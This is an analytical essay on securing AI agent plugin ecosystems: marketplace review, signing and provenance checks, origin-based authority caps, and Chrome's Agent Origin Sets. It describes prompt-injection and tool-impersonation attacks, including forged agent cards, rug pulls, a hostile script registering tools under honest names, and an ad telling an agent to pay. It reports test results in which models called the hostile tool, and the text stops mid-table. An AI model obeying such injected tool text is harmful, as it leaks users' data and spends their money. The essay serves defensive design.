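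DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released an agent program called DeepSeek Harness in August 2026. Nearly every part of it is a plugin that users can replace. By 4 November it had 1.54 million daily users and about 35,000 third-party plugins, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026). DeepSeek said it would build an official marketplace.

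The 35,000 plugins already exist outside any store, and the reported plan for a marketplace does not commit DeepSeek to admitting them all. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng, adds that DeepSeek promised to improve plugin security. It mentions no rules for reviewing plugins, so it is too early to say whether the marketplace will screen plugins or only list them.

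Harness has shown what happens when no one has to approve plugins. When the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) examined its plugins in late August, about 11,000 GitHub repositories carried the tag "dsh-plugin", which anyone could add to any repository. The fourth result under the tag was a CV generator from 2020, six years older than Harness, according to Leiphone's *我们拆了 1.1 万个 DeepSeek Harness 插件，发现官方几乎没有建立插件治理机制*. Someone had gone through the repositories and published 1,883 rejections, 93% of them because Harness could not install the repository as a plugin. By Leiphone's strictest count, fewer than a thousand of the 11,000 were in use.

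An approved list could therefore leave out most of the entries with little loss to users, though it would exclude some working code. Leiphone looked at 50 of the rejected repositories and found only one that was practically empty. Others had working code that the author had never packaged properly, a problem a helpful reviewer could have pointed out.

Harness had no official store, so other developers built their own. The most downloaded plugin was dsh-market, which lets users search for, install and update other plugins. It had about 159,000 downloads a week, roughly a quarter as many as the main Harness package. Users can add several such markets, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness插件系统被吐槽 负责人承诺升级* (2026). Harness therefore already has the competition that is supposed to restrain gatekeepers, but these markets did not take on the duties that would make a gatekeeper accountable. Leiphone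 found no official directory, no list of recommended plugins and no signatures.

Controlling which plugins can be installed matters more in Harness because the program did little to restrain a plugin after installation. Leiphone wrote a test plugin that tried nine actions under each of the three file-permission settings, from read-only to full access. All nine succeeded under every setting. DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* advises people to install only plugins from trusted sources that "have been reviewed". It gives an address for reporting vulnerabilities but does not name a reviewer.

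*DeepSeek Harness* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), argues that DeepSeek wants to control the channel through which people reach AI models. So far the company has let users connect competitors' models, and the commentary predicts that Harness would lose its appeal if DeepSeek tried to lock users in. It also points out that security review, compatibility testing and version management become more expensive as a plugin system opens up.

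If reviewing a plugin took an hour, a first review of 35,000 plugins would keep about 20 people busy for a year, which a large company could afford. If every plugin changed once a month and each change took another hour to review, the work would require more than 200 people permanently. Scanners can do some of this work, but Red Hat (2026) considers prompt injection through skill files the most dangerous way to attack through a Claude Code plugin and says that no automated defence against it exists.

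A gatekeeper can limit its work by admitting fewer plugins, as Docker does, or by reviewing a plugin only when enough people ask for it. Sub-registries could also publish their scan results so that others don't have to repeat the scans. The first two measures slow the growth of coverage, so a gatekeeper has to accept less coverage in order to review plugins carefully. If DeepSeek opens its marketplace with most of the 35,000 plugins in it, human reviewers will probably have read very few of them.

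## The case for letting anyone answer who can prove where the plugin came from

Human reviewers cannot keep up with 35,000 plugins, but a computer can check all their signatures within minutes. This allows a middle position in which anyone may answer an agent's request for a plugin, but the client refuses an answer if its source is anonymous or someone has altered it.

Web certificates already work this way. Any site owner can get one by showing control of a domain, and nobody reviews the site first. The browser checks the certificate when it connects and warns the user if the check fails. The authorities that issue certificates do not decide which shops deserve customers, so they have much less power than a marketplace to favour one coupon company over another. A coupon site that opened last week can get a certificate the same day it applies.

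Proof of source also makes other safeguards more useful. A security report on version 1.2 of a coupon plugin helps only if the client can tell that it has version 1.2. Similarly, under Model Context Protocol, each client is supposed to weigh a tool's hints by what it knows about the server, so it needs to know which server it is using. But Model Context Protocol advises clients not to tell servers apart by the names servers give themselves, which need not be unique.

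Verification also discourages abuse, because a client can block all of a publisher's plugins at once and a cheated customer knows whom to complain to. This deters established companies more than swindlers, who can buy a new domain for a few dollars. A client could be more suspicious of very new domains, but that would bring back some of the disadvantage for newcomers that open admission is meant to avoid.

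Five checks could supply the proof:

| Check | What it proves | Who has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a domain | The publisher controlled a particular domain at the time of the check | The domain name system and whoever ran the check |
| Publisher's signature | The holder of a particular key or account signed exactly these files | Whoever links the key to the publisher, and the publisher's own security |
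| Build record | A particular build service made the package from a particular source | The build service and, at lower levels, every developer who can influence the build |
| Content hash with pinning | The content is the same as when the client approved it | Whoever approved the first version |
| Signed tool description | The publisher issued this exact name, description and input format | The same parties as for a signature on files |

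### Control of a domain

A publisher can prove that it controls a domain with a matching pair of keys, as in the MCP Registry. With a remote server, the client can check the domain more directly, because the server sends a certificate for the domain when it sets up an encrypted connection.

*Discovery of Model Context Protocol Servers via DNS TXT Records*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, would let clients skip the registry. A company would publish its MCP server's address and cryptographic identity under its own domain, and any client that knows the domain could look them up. A second record would give the company's legal entity and registration number. These details would help a cheated customer more than a domain name would, but the company writes the record itself, so someone still has to check it against the official register.

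Proof of domain control works only if the client knows which domain to expect, because the owners of coupons.example and coupon.example can each prove control of their own domain. The check also can't distinguish the shop from an advertising script in the shop's page unless the browser issues a separate credential for each tool.

### A publisher's signature

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The publisher signs a file with the private key, and anyone can check the result with the public key. The check fails if a single character of the file has changed. In practice, the hard parts are keeping the private key safe and knowing who a public key belongs to.

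Sigstore, a software signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with a GitHub, Google or Microsoft account, and the signing program creates a pair of keys in memory. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to the account. The program signs the package and destroys the private key. A public log then records the signature, the public key, a fingerprint of the package and the time. A client can check that the signature matches the package, that the account is the expected one, and that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.

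If a thief takes over the publisher's account, Sigstore will issue the thief a valid certificate. The log keeps a permanent record of the certificate, but somebody has to notice it. Sigstore's *Security model* makes users responsible for watching the log for certificates issued in their name, and a small coupon company may well not.

NVIDIA signs the skills it publishes. According to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, one signature covers the whole folder, including scripts that an agent can run without reading. Strict verification fails if someone has added a file since the signing. NVIDIA recommends it for production, but the sample commands in one of its posts include the option to ignore unsigned files. A developer who copied them would not notice an added script. NVIDIA also keeps the certificate needed for the check in the same GitHub repository as the skills. An attacker who took over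 the repository could replace both, and only users who had saved the old certificate would see the check fail.

### A record of how the package was built

The source code of a coupon plugin may be public and clean while the package that users download contains something else. A build record, signed through the build service, addresses this by listing the service that built the package, the source repository and the workflow (the automated steps the service followed). The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades such records by how hard they are to falsify.

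Some package registries also use the build service's identity to decide who may publish. Developers used to give their build systems a long-lived token, which Datadog Security Labs compares to a stand-in for a person with all of that person's rights. Such a token often covers many packages, so one leak can do wide damage. Under trusted publishing, the registry instead accepts releases from a particular workflow, which authenticates with a short-lived token.

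In May 2026, attackers got around this protection at TanStack, a project that publishes JavaScript libraries through the npm registry. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that they released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The attackers first proposed a code change, which one of TanStack's workflows ran automatically with the project's own privileges. Their code planted files in a cache that the release workflow later used. When that workflow ran, the planted code read the identity token from memory and published the packages. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* points out that the attackers did not need to change the release workflow itself.

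All 84 releases had valid build records with the correct repository and workflow, so a client that compared the records with the expected builder would have accepted the packages. SLSA (2026) explains that npm's records meet Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authentic record. Level 2 stops an impostor who cannot build from the real project's repository. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and from the signing credentials. That isolation would have blocked this attack.

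The workflow runs that released the malicious packages ended in failure, so an alert on releases from failed runs could also have found them within minutes. Another way to catch such packages is for independent parties to rebuild them from the same source and compare the results. But as SLSA acknowledges, even Level 3 doesn't show whether the source code was written with good intentions. For example, a coupon plugin that openly collects addresses in its public code could have a perfect build record.

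Build records also help only with code the client downloads. The publisher of a remote server could show the record for one program and run another, and the client ordinarily couldn't tell.

### Hashes and pinning

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. Pinning means saving the hash of an approved plugin and refusing anything that doesn't match. The client can do this without the publisher's help. Unlike a signature, a pin protects against a publisher who turns dishonest, because the publisher can sign a harmful update but can't make it match the old hash. However, if the approved version was already malicious, pinning keeps it in place.

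With a remote MCP server, the client can pin only what it receives, mainly the tool descriptions. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes a program between the agent and its servers that compares each tool's input format with a stored baseline and raises an alert if the format has changed.

MCP's July revision makes such comparisons easier. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections, and servers should keep it in a stable order. The list may still depend on the user's permissions, so a client should hash each tool separately. Otherwise, a shopper who logs in and gains access to one more tool could trigger a false alarm.

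A coupon server can start selling its users' addresses without changing its description. Pinning a skill covers more, because the client has the whole folder, but the pin does not cover any web page the agent opens when following the skill's instructions. Whether coding agents enforce a pin when the plugin runs is a separate problem.

### Signed tool descriptions

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding signatures to MCP's tool descriptions to counter two attacks. In the first, an impostor copies the name and description of a trusted document scanner and claims the same maker, so neither the user nor the model can tell the two tools apart. In the second, a "rug pull", a publisher changes a tool after the user has approved it.

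Under ETDI, the publisher signs the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. The client checks the signature before the user or the model sees the tool. It then looks for an earlier approval:

- If the tool is new, or its version number is higher than before, the client asks the user to approve it.
- If the version number is the same but the hash has changed, the client logs possible tampering and asks again.
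- If the version is older than the approved one, the client logs a warning and follows its own policy.

The last rule is too permissive for a client meant to refuse false answers. An attacker could present an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw, and the simplified code in the proposal would accept it unless the client's developer has added a rule to reject it.

The signature also doesn't fully protect against impostors. The items that Bhatt and colleagues list for signing do not include the server's address, so a dishonest server might copy a signed description along with its signature. To catch this, the client would also need to check that the server's domain belongs to the signer. Bhatt and colleagues also propose that a trusted identity provider issue tokens tied to a particular tool and version. This would help with impostors and allow central revocation, but it adds another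 party to trust.

ETDI can miss some rug pulls. In the proposal's example, a wallpaper tool starts searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them, but keeps its old version number. ETDI would detect a change in the signed description, or in a hash of the tool's technical interface if the publisher included one. But a publisher could add the theft to the server's code without changing either. Enforced limits on what the tool can reach might stop the theft, but those limits restrict the tool's authority and do not depend on knowing who wrote it.

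A similar method is already part of A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol agents use to delegate work to other agents. Each agent publishes a card with its abilities, its address and the ways to log in. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack in which a forged card copies a trusted one and changes only the address, so that the client sends its work to the attacker. A signature on the card covers the address, so the client can detect the change. Before signing, the publisher puts the card's data into a standard order and spacing, because otherwise two programs could write the same card differently and the check would fail on a card nobody had altered.

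An A2A signature can include a link to the public key, so a forger could supply a card, a signature and a key that all match. The client has to decide separately whether the key belongs to an organisation it would give work to. This is why Ghumare says that signing protects a card's integrity but does not establish identity.

### The checks in order

Ordinary code should run the checks, and it should do so before the model reads the offer. A client could combine them as follows:

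1. **Find the claimed source.** The client reads which domain or account the offer claims to come from and confirms it. If the offer makes no claim, or the claim is false, the client drops it.
2. **Check the signature.** The client uses a key that it already trusts or has obtained from the confirmed source. A missing or invalid signature means refusal.
3. **Check expiry.** With a long-lived key, the client refuses the offer if the key has expired. With Sigstore, the certificate will normally have expired by then, so the client checks that it was valid at the time of signing.
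4. **Check revocation.** The client looks for a notice that the publisher has withdrawn the key or that someone has withdrawn this version. If it cannot reach the list, it should refuse a new plugin, because a missed coupon costs less than a stolen address.
5. **Check the build record.** For downloaded code, the client compares the builder, repository and workflow with the ones it expects. A valid record from an unexpected repository should fail.
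6. **Compare the hash.** If the client has approved this plugin before, it refuses older versions and asks for a new approval of any other change. If the plugin is new, the client saves the hash once someone has approved it.
7. **Show the offer to the model.** The client repeats the comparison whenever it fetches the description or the files again.

Bhatt and colleagues let clients hide an unverified tool, show a warning or block it. Under this position, clients must hide or block the tool, because a warning would reach the model together with the attacker's text.

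Sigstore's short-lived certificates mostly remove the need to revoke keys, because a thief can't use a key that no longer exists. But clients still need a list of withdrawn versions, because the signature on a malicious version stays valid even after people discover the problem. Whoever maintains that list has some of a gatekeeper's power. Maintaining it is still much less work than reviewing every plugin, since it only has to include versions already known to be bad.

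Publishers also need to change keys carefully. A2A allows several signatures on one card, so a publisher can sign with both the old and new keys during the change. It forbids clients to use expired or revoked keys.

### The four coupon offers

Suppose the shop signs its tool descriptions, and the shopping agent has used the shop's tool and the registry's coupon server before. Three of the four offers are now false in some way. The advertising script presents its tool as the shop's own. Since the user approved the coupon server's tool, its publisher has changed it to require an e-mail address. The unknown site offers a well-known coupon company's skill with an altered script. A dash means the check does not apply.

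| Offer | Domain | Signature on files | Build record | Pinned hash | Signed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's own tool | Passes | – | – | Passes | Passes |
| Advertiser's tool, posing as the shop's | Passes | – | – | Stopped if the text differs | Stopped if the text differs |
| Coupon server that now wants an e-mail address | Passes | – | – | Stopped until approved | Passes, but the client asks again |
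| Altered copy of a known company's skill | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped if the client has the original's hash | – |

The skill is the easiest to stop because the client holds all of its files. The advertiser's tool is harder to stop because the script could copy the shop's signed description word for word and attach its own code, and the tool would pass every check that applies. The coupon server identifies itself accurately, so only the need for a renewed approval would keep it from getting the customer's e-mail address.

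A client has to set different requirements for each kind of plugin, because some honest offers can't pass every check. The shop's tool, for example, has no package to sign, so it would fail a signature check. The client will also turn away honest developers who don't know how to sign their plugins, and these may include the developer of the unknown site with the best coupon.

Suppose instead that the unknown site registers a domain, signs the skill under its own name and publishes a proper build record, but the script still sends the customer's address to a data broker. Every check passes, because none of them proves that a plugin is harmless. NVIDIA makes the same point about its own signatures, which it recommends adding only after a scan and a review. The checks also don't prove that a plugin suits the task. A correctly signed coupon tool may cover only shops in another country.

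### What was compulsory by late 2026

Most of these checks remained optional. The tool definition that Model Context Protocol (MCP) published in July has no field for a signature or a hash. The same revision tightened logins, for instance by requiring clients to keep credentials from different authorization servers separate. This protects the user's access to a server but does not authenticate the tool descriptions that the server sends. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the revision as moving critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

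Signed descriptions could still become part of MCP. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing tool definitions and individual messages, using a layer around the existing protocol. It is an individual's draft and expires in February 2027 unless renewed. The next MCP release is planned for 30 March 2027, and the deadline for new features is normally two and a half months earlier, so a proposal that isn't ready by mid-January would probably have to wait until September.

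A2A has a standard way to sign cards but lets developers decide whether to use it. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, developers using AG2, a toolkit for building agents, must turn on card signing and verification separately. Agent Plugins 1.0 does not require signatures either. NVIDIA still calls its skill signing an experiment, and its instructions have users run the verification themselves.

Domain proof is the most established of the five. The MCP Registry requires publishers to prove they control a domain or a GitHub account before publication, and browsers attach the true origin to every WebMCP tool. A client could enforce domain checks and pin tool descriptions today without any changes from publishers. But a client that required signed descriptions would have to refuse every MCP server that implements only the standard.

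## The case for capping a plugin's authority by its approved origin

A coupon skill that sends customers' addresses to a data broker can pass every provenance check, and a reviewer can overlook the script that does it. Since some bad plugins will get through, a client also needs a way to limit the damage they do. An authority cap is an upper limit on a plugin's authority that the client enforces outside the model and the plugin can't change. The user, an organisation or a platform approves an origin for a stated set of permissions, and no plugin from that origin gets more than those, regardless of its description. If the cap denies the coupon skill access to customers' addresses, the skill can't send them to the broker.

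A cap also makes approval easier. The reviewer has to judge only whether it would be tolerable for a hostile site to see baskets and try out coupon codes, rather than whether the coupon site's code is trustworthy and will stay that way. That judgment holds for later versions too, because even if the publisher of a remote server changes its code, the new code has only the old permissions.

The client doesn't have to exclude unapproved origins either. It can give each one a very small default grant, just enough to suggest a code, so that a new coupon site can compete immediately. But a cap can't prevent harm within the grant. For example, a site allowed to read baskets can keep a record of what each customer buys.

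### The intersection rule

Older security research and Chrome's design for agents share this idea, though none of them puts it into a single formula for plugins. A formal version needs three sets of permissions:

- **G(o), the grant:** what the user, organisation or platform allows origin o to do.
- **N(t), the need:** what task t requires.
- **U(u), the user's own permissions:** what user u may do.

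The authority of a plugin p is whatever all three sets have in common:

A(p) = G(o) ∩ N(t) ∩ U(u)

Each set prevents a different kind of excess authority. Without the grant, any plugin that answered the request would get every permission the task needs. Without the limit to what the task needs, an approved travel site could read the user's calendar while the agent was looking for a boot coupon. Without the limit to the user's own permissions, an employee could open confidential files through a plugin that has wider access than the employee does.

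Often several sources influence a single call, as when the advertiser's tool gets the agent to open the mailbox. For a call c that sources from origins o₁ to oₖ have shaped, the client therefore intersects all of their grants:

A(c) = G(o₁) ∩ … ∩ G(oₖ) ∩ N(t) ∩ U(u)

An extra source can remove permissions from this set but cannot add any, so a hostile plugin gains no permissions by persuading the agent to call a more powerful plugin. The user's instructions carry all of the user's permissions, so they don't shrink the set.

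It is hard to determine which sources "shaped" a call, because a language model draws on everything in its context and nobody can reliably tell which passage led to which call. A cautious client would count every source whose text was in the context when the model wrote the call.

When an action falls outside the set, the client can refuse it if the user isn't allowed to take it or the task doesn't need it. If the action is blocked only because one of the sources lacks the permission, the client can ask the user, whose consent then serves as a grant for that one action.

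### A payment that the coupon tool urges

Suppose the user has asked the agent to find a coupon and then buy the boots. The shop and the coupon site are both approved origins, with different grants:

| Permission | User has it | Task needs it | Shop's grant | Coupon site's grant | Call shaped by the shop | Call shaped by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the basket | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
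| Apply a code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay with the saved card | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed | Ask the user |
| Read the delivery address | Yes | No | Yes | No | Refused | Refused |
| Read the mailbox | Yes | No | No | No | Refused | Refused |

The agent sends the contents of the basket to the coupon tool. The tool returns a code, with a note that the code expires in two minutes and the agent should pay immediately. The model then calls the shop's payment tool. By now its context includes text from the user, the shop and the coupon site, so the client works out:

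{read basket, apply code, read address, pay} ∩ {read basket, apply code} ∩ {read basket, apply code, pay} ∩ U(u) = {read basket, apply code}

The resulting permissions don't include payment, so the client asks the user for approval, showing the shop, the amount and the fact that the coupon site's text came before the request. The note may well be true, since many coupons expire quickly, but the client doesn't need to check. If only the shop had influenced the call, the agent could have paid without asking.

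If the note had requested order confirmations from the mailbox instead, the client would have refused without asking, because buying boots doesn't require the mailbox. Needless questions are worth avoiding, since *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people often overlook warnings and that frequent permission prompts make them less careful.

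### Least privilege, integrity levels and the confused deputy

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder named the principle of least privilege, which limits a program to what its task needs. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error, and they added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. They also wanted systems to deny access by default. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually leads to a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a rule that blocks access can go unnoticed for a long time. An unapproved origin should therefore start with little or no authority.

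Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed how to control information after its release to a program, which they called "putting strings on information". A tax adviser, for example, needs to know a client's income but shouldn't pass it on to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Few computers could enforce such a limit at the time. ADEPT partly did, by recording the classifications of all the data that went into a file and giving the file the highest one.

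ADEPT's labels protected secrets. The Biba integrity model, also from the 1970s, uses labels against sabotage, where the danger is that unreliable data will affect something important. It gives every program and file an integrity level. Under its low-water-mark policy, a program that reads a less reliable file drops to that file's level:

new level = min(program's level, file's level)

From then on, the program may change only files at or below its new level, and it may not call programs above that level. Unreliable data therefore can't reach an important file, however many programs pass it along.

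The intersection rule generalizes this minimum. If each origin could do everything that less trusted origins could, the intersection would be the smallest grant. But web origins can't be ranked this way. A shop may charge the card but not read mail, and a mail provider may do the reverse, so a call that both have shaped may do neither.

The intersection rule inherits a serious drawback from the low-water mark. Under the low-water mark, a program's level can only fall, so reading one unreliable file can make it lose access to files it needs until it restarts. Similarly, an agent that has read one coupon page would have to ask about every payment until it started a fresh context.

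Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes what happens when a program can't keep its own permissions apart from its user's. Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, had a compiler with permission to write in its own directory, where it kept statistics. Users could also tell the compiler where to save debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy explains that the compiler had both its own permissions and the user's, but no way to specify which to use for each file.

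Intersecting the two would have protected the billing file, assuming users couldn't write to it. But it would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics, because ordinary users presumably couldn't write to that file either. Hardy's solution was a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and authorises its use. The compiler would hold a token for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A shopping client could likewise give the coupon tool a token for this one basket instead of access to the customer's account. The grant would still determine which tokens the client may give to the tool's origin.

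### Why Java and .NET gave up permissions based on origin

Java and Microsoft's .NET, two platforms for writing and running software, both tied permissions to where code came from. Java's first version confined every applet, a small program that a web page loads, to a sandbox that limited what it could do. Version 1.1 removed all of those limits for any applet signed by someone the user's computer trusted.

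Version 1.2 separated the two. *Implementing Protection Domains in the Java Development Kit 1.2* (Gong and Schemers, 1998) describes a policy in which the user or an administrator grants particular permissions to code from a particular address, with or without a particular signature. In the paper's example, applets from one page on Sun Microsystems' website may read and write temporary files and connect to Sun's computers.

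When one piece of code called another, Java checked the whole chain of callers and allowed an operation only if all of them had permission for it. An applet with few permissions therefore gained none by calling system code that had more. But sometimes the system code had to use its own permissions on the applet's behalf. OpenJDK's *JEP 486* gives the example of a program that asks for the local time. Java has to read a time-zone file that the program may have no permission to open. Java therefore let trusted code perform an operation under its own permissions, and the check then ignored that code's callers.

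A shopping client could use a similar exception to reduce the drawback of the low-water mark. Ordinary code could pass on the coupon site's reply only if it was a string of at most 20 letters and digits. The model would never read the site's note about paying immediately, so the client could reasonably let the agent keep its permission to pay.

Java's own check would have missed the payment prompted by the coupon tool's output. It examined only the code that was waiting for the current operation to finish, and the coupon tool has already finished when the model acts on its output. So a client for agents has to record where the text in the model's context came from, as well as which program is calling which.

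.NET judged code by similar evidence, which according to Microsoft included its site, network zone, publisher's signature and hash. Rules called code groups then mapped the evidence to permissions, as Microsoft's *Security Policy Model* explains. Microsoft turned off this policy for whole machines in version 4 of the .NET Framework. Microsoft's *Security Changes in the .NET Framework 4* calls the policy powerful but complicated and restrictive. The policy also didn't cover programs written outside .NET, so its guarantees were limited. Developers also misunderstood how to request permissions. If they listed a program's optional permissions, they unknowingly refused every permission not on the list.

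Programs that people started directly then ran with full trust, although web browsers and other hosts could still restrict the code they ran. Microsoft's later *Code Access Security Policy Compatibility and Migration* goes further. It tells developers not to use the remaining permission system as a security boundary based on code's origin, and says Microsoft will not patch newly discovered ways to escape its sandbox.

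Java followed in 2021, when OpenJDK's *JEP 411* proposed removing the Security Manager, the part of Java that enforced permissions. Oracle now lists it as permanently disabled. Applets had disappeared by the time of the proposal, and few other programs used the Security Manager. To restrict even one kind of access, a developer had to work out and grant every other permission the program needed. The program also needed the permissions of the libraries it called, unless those libraries correctly used the exception for trusted code. Many developers found it easiest to grant every permission, and according to OpenJDK, most of the few applications that turned the Security Manager on did so.

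Not all of these problems would affect agents. Java needed hundreds of checks throughout its libraries, and they slowed programs down so much that Java left them off by default. A client for agents has fewer operations to check because tool calls already pass through it, and a quick check adds little delay when the model takes seconds to respond.

Other problems would carry over. A cap that covers only tool calls has the same gap as .NET's policy, because a local MCP server can act outside those calls. So the client also has to confine the server through the operating system or a container, which is roughly what OpenJDK now recommends for Java. Somebody also has to write the grants, and if professional developers found it easiest to allow everything, shoppers are unlikely to be more patient. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that protection must be easy enough that people routinely use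 it correctly. The maker of a shopping agent therefore probably has to supply sensible grants for common kinds of site.

### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

Google's Chrome browser avoids asking users to write grants by working out for each task which origins the agent may use. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, introduced this design, called Agent Origin Sets, in December 2025. An agent works across sites where the user is logged in, so an attacker who hijacks it could carry data between them despite the browser's usual separation of origins. The design therefore has two sets of origins for each session:

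- **Read-only origins** are those whose content the agent may read.
- **Read-writable origins** are those where the agent may also click and type.

If a frame's origin is in neither set, Chrome doesn't show its content to the model. Chrome lets data from the readable origins flow only to the writable ones. In the coupon search, the shop would be writable, the coupon site could be read-only, and the mailbox would be in neither set. Even if the coupon page caused the model to look for order confirmations, the browser wouldn't supply them.

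The model that plans the agent's steps proposes origins, and a separate gating function decides which of them are relevant to the task. The gating function doesn't receive untrusted page content. If it did, text on a page could persuade it to approve that page's origin, and the task's needs would no longer limit which origins are approved. But the planning model reads the pages, so a hostile page may still influence which origins it proposes.

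Chrome applies further checks when the agent moves to a new site. A separate model checks whether the site is relevant, using only a summary of the proposed action. If the agent's model writes a web address itself, a fixed rule allows only known public addresses, because the model could otherwise leak private data by putting it in the address. For tools outside the web, Chrome distinguishes calls that read from calls that write and checks whether they suit the task.

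Agent Origin Sets correspond mainly to N(t), the task's needs. An origin is included because it is relevant, and no standing grant limits what each site may cause the agent to do. The sets also apply to the whole session, so once the shop is writable, the agent may click there whether the user or the coupon page suggested it. Chrome handles the urged payment separately. Parker says that before a purchase, a message or another consequential action, the agent "will try to pause" and ask the user to approve the step or complete it. Some of these confirmations depend on classifiers that recognise consequential actions, so they are less certain than a fixed list of permissions.

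Chrome began with a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome and six other agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. When they asked Chrome's agent about a page, it also read frames from other origins. The lack of a separate limit on reading would explain this, but a gating function might also have judged the frames relevant to a question about the whole page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't find a prompt injection that worked on Chrome, but they considered it unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well that judgement withstands malicious input. They recommend that browsers reliably record where everything an agent reads came from. A client would also need such a record to intersect the grants of several sources.

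Google's description in August 2026 was less specific. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) writes that Chrome limits an agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task" and requires a person's approval before high-stakes actions. The post doesn't distinguish read-only from read-writable origins, so it is unclear whether Chrome has moved beyond the simpler version. It does say that an employee's agent may not see or export data that the employee may not, a limit that corresponds to U(u).

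### Falling trust and fixed permissions

Most permission systems check who an agent is and then give it a fixed set of permissions. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, calls the resulting weakness a trust-authorisation mismatch. An agent that deserved its permissions when it started work may no longer deserve them after reading a hostile web page, but it keeps them. Permission to read e-mail, for instance, lets an agent summarise meeting notes but also extract password-reset links.

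Shi and colleagues divide an agent's work into belief (what it takes to be true), intention (what it plans to do) and permission (what the system lets it do). They found that research on defences concentrates on belief and intention and neglects permission. To connect the three, they propose comparing trust with risk before every action:

safety margin = (trust in beliefs × trust in the plan) ÷ risk of the action

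Trust in the model's beliefs depends on where the information came from, how certain the model is and whether its conclusions are consistent. Trust in the plan depends on the tool and on how safe its output is likely to be. Risk is the highest of three scores: how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to undo and how far its effects extend. If trust exceeds risk by a wide margin, the action goes ahead. If the margin is moderate, the system asks the user, and if it is low, the system blocks the action.

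In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, an advertisement contains an instruction to transfer $100, which the agent can read but people can't see. The agent has permission to view the screen and open the banking app, so fixed permissions wouldn't stop the transfer. They give the web page's provenance a score of 0.1 and the accuracy of the text recognition 0.9, so trust in beliefs is 0.09. With 0.3 for the plan and 1.0 for the risk, the margin is 0.027. This is below their threshold of 1.5, so the system asks the user to confirm the transfer and highlights the advertisement containing the instruction.

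The example shows why the source of an instruction should affect permissions, but the numbers are only illustrative. By the survey's definitions, the system should have blocked an action with such a low score without asking. If trust can't exceed 1, an action with a risk of 1.0 can never score 1.5, even when the user directly orders it. Shi and colleagues say the framework is a way to organise existing research, not a rigid guide.

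The intersection rule needs no scores to handle the same loss of trust, because the agent loses its permission to pay as soon as the coupon site's text enters its context. The rule also doesn't depend on the model's certainty, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge an attacker might be able to fake.

They also argue that fixed permissions are inadequate in principle, because no program can determine in advance whether an arbitrary agent will ever break its rules. They derive this from the proof that no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). But a client can enforce a cap without predicting what the agent will do. When the agent attempts a payment, the client can check whether that payment is in the permitted set. The argument therefore counts more against vetting agents in advance than against capping them. Shi and colleagues themselves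 conclude that managing permissions is the most practical way to impose limits that people can verify.

Another of their examples is harder to prevent with a list of permissions. In December 2025, WeChat and Alipay reportedly froze the accounts of many people who used the Doubao AI phone, whose built-in agent can operate other apps. The agent had been tapping the screen faster than a human could to buy tickets and goods in flash sales, and the services took it for a malicious bot. The users had asked for the purchases, the task required tapping, and the agent had permission to tap, so the intersection rule would have allowed every tap. To prevent this, a grant would have to limit how fast the agent may act as well as what it may do.

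## Whether an agent or a scanner can tell a hostile plugin from an honest one

Capping a plugin's authority works even if nobody has recognised the plugin as hostile, but the other positions depend on somebody recognising it at some point. If any source may answer, the agent has to judge each offer during the task. A marketplace judges plugins earlier and usually leaves much of the work to a scanner. With proof of provenance, somebody still has to judge later whether the plugin is hostile.

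Letting anyone answer an agent's request for a plugin is safe and takes little effort if agents and scanners are good at telling hostile plugins from honest ones. Stricter rules would then exclude useful plugins for little gain. If agents and scanners are bad at it, letting anyone answer is safe only when the plugins can do very little.

### Hostile tools in a WebMCP page

In June 2026, researchers tested what agents do when a third-party script in a web page adds hostile tools during a task. The shop's advertising script could do the same. The page and its own tools are honest, but the script can register tools beside them to get the agent to hand over data from the task. The researchers ran four task scenarios with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and measured how often the agent called the hostile tool and how often it still finished the user's task.

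In some attacks, the script replaced an honest tool, either by registering its own tool first under the same name or by swapping it in partway through the task. In others, the script left the honest tools in place and added a hostile one, with a description that made it sound necessary for the task.

| What the script did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | Tasks completed |
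|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered first under an honest tool's name | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
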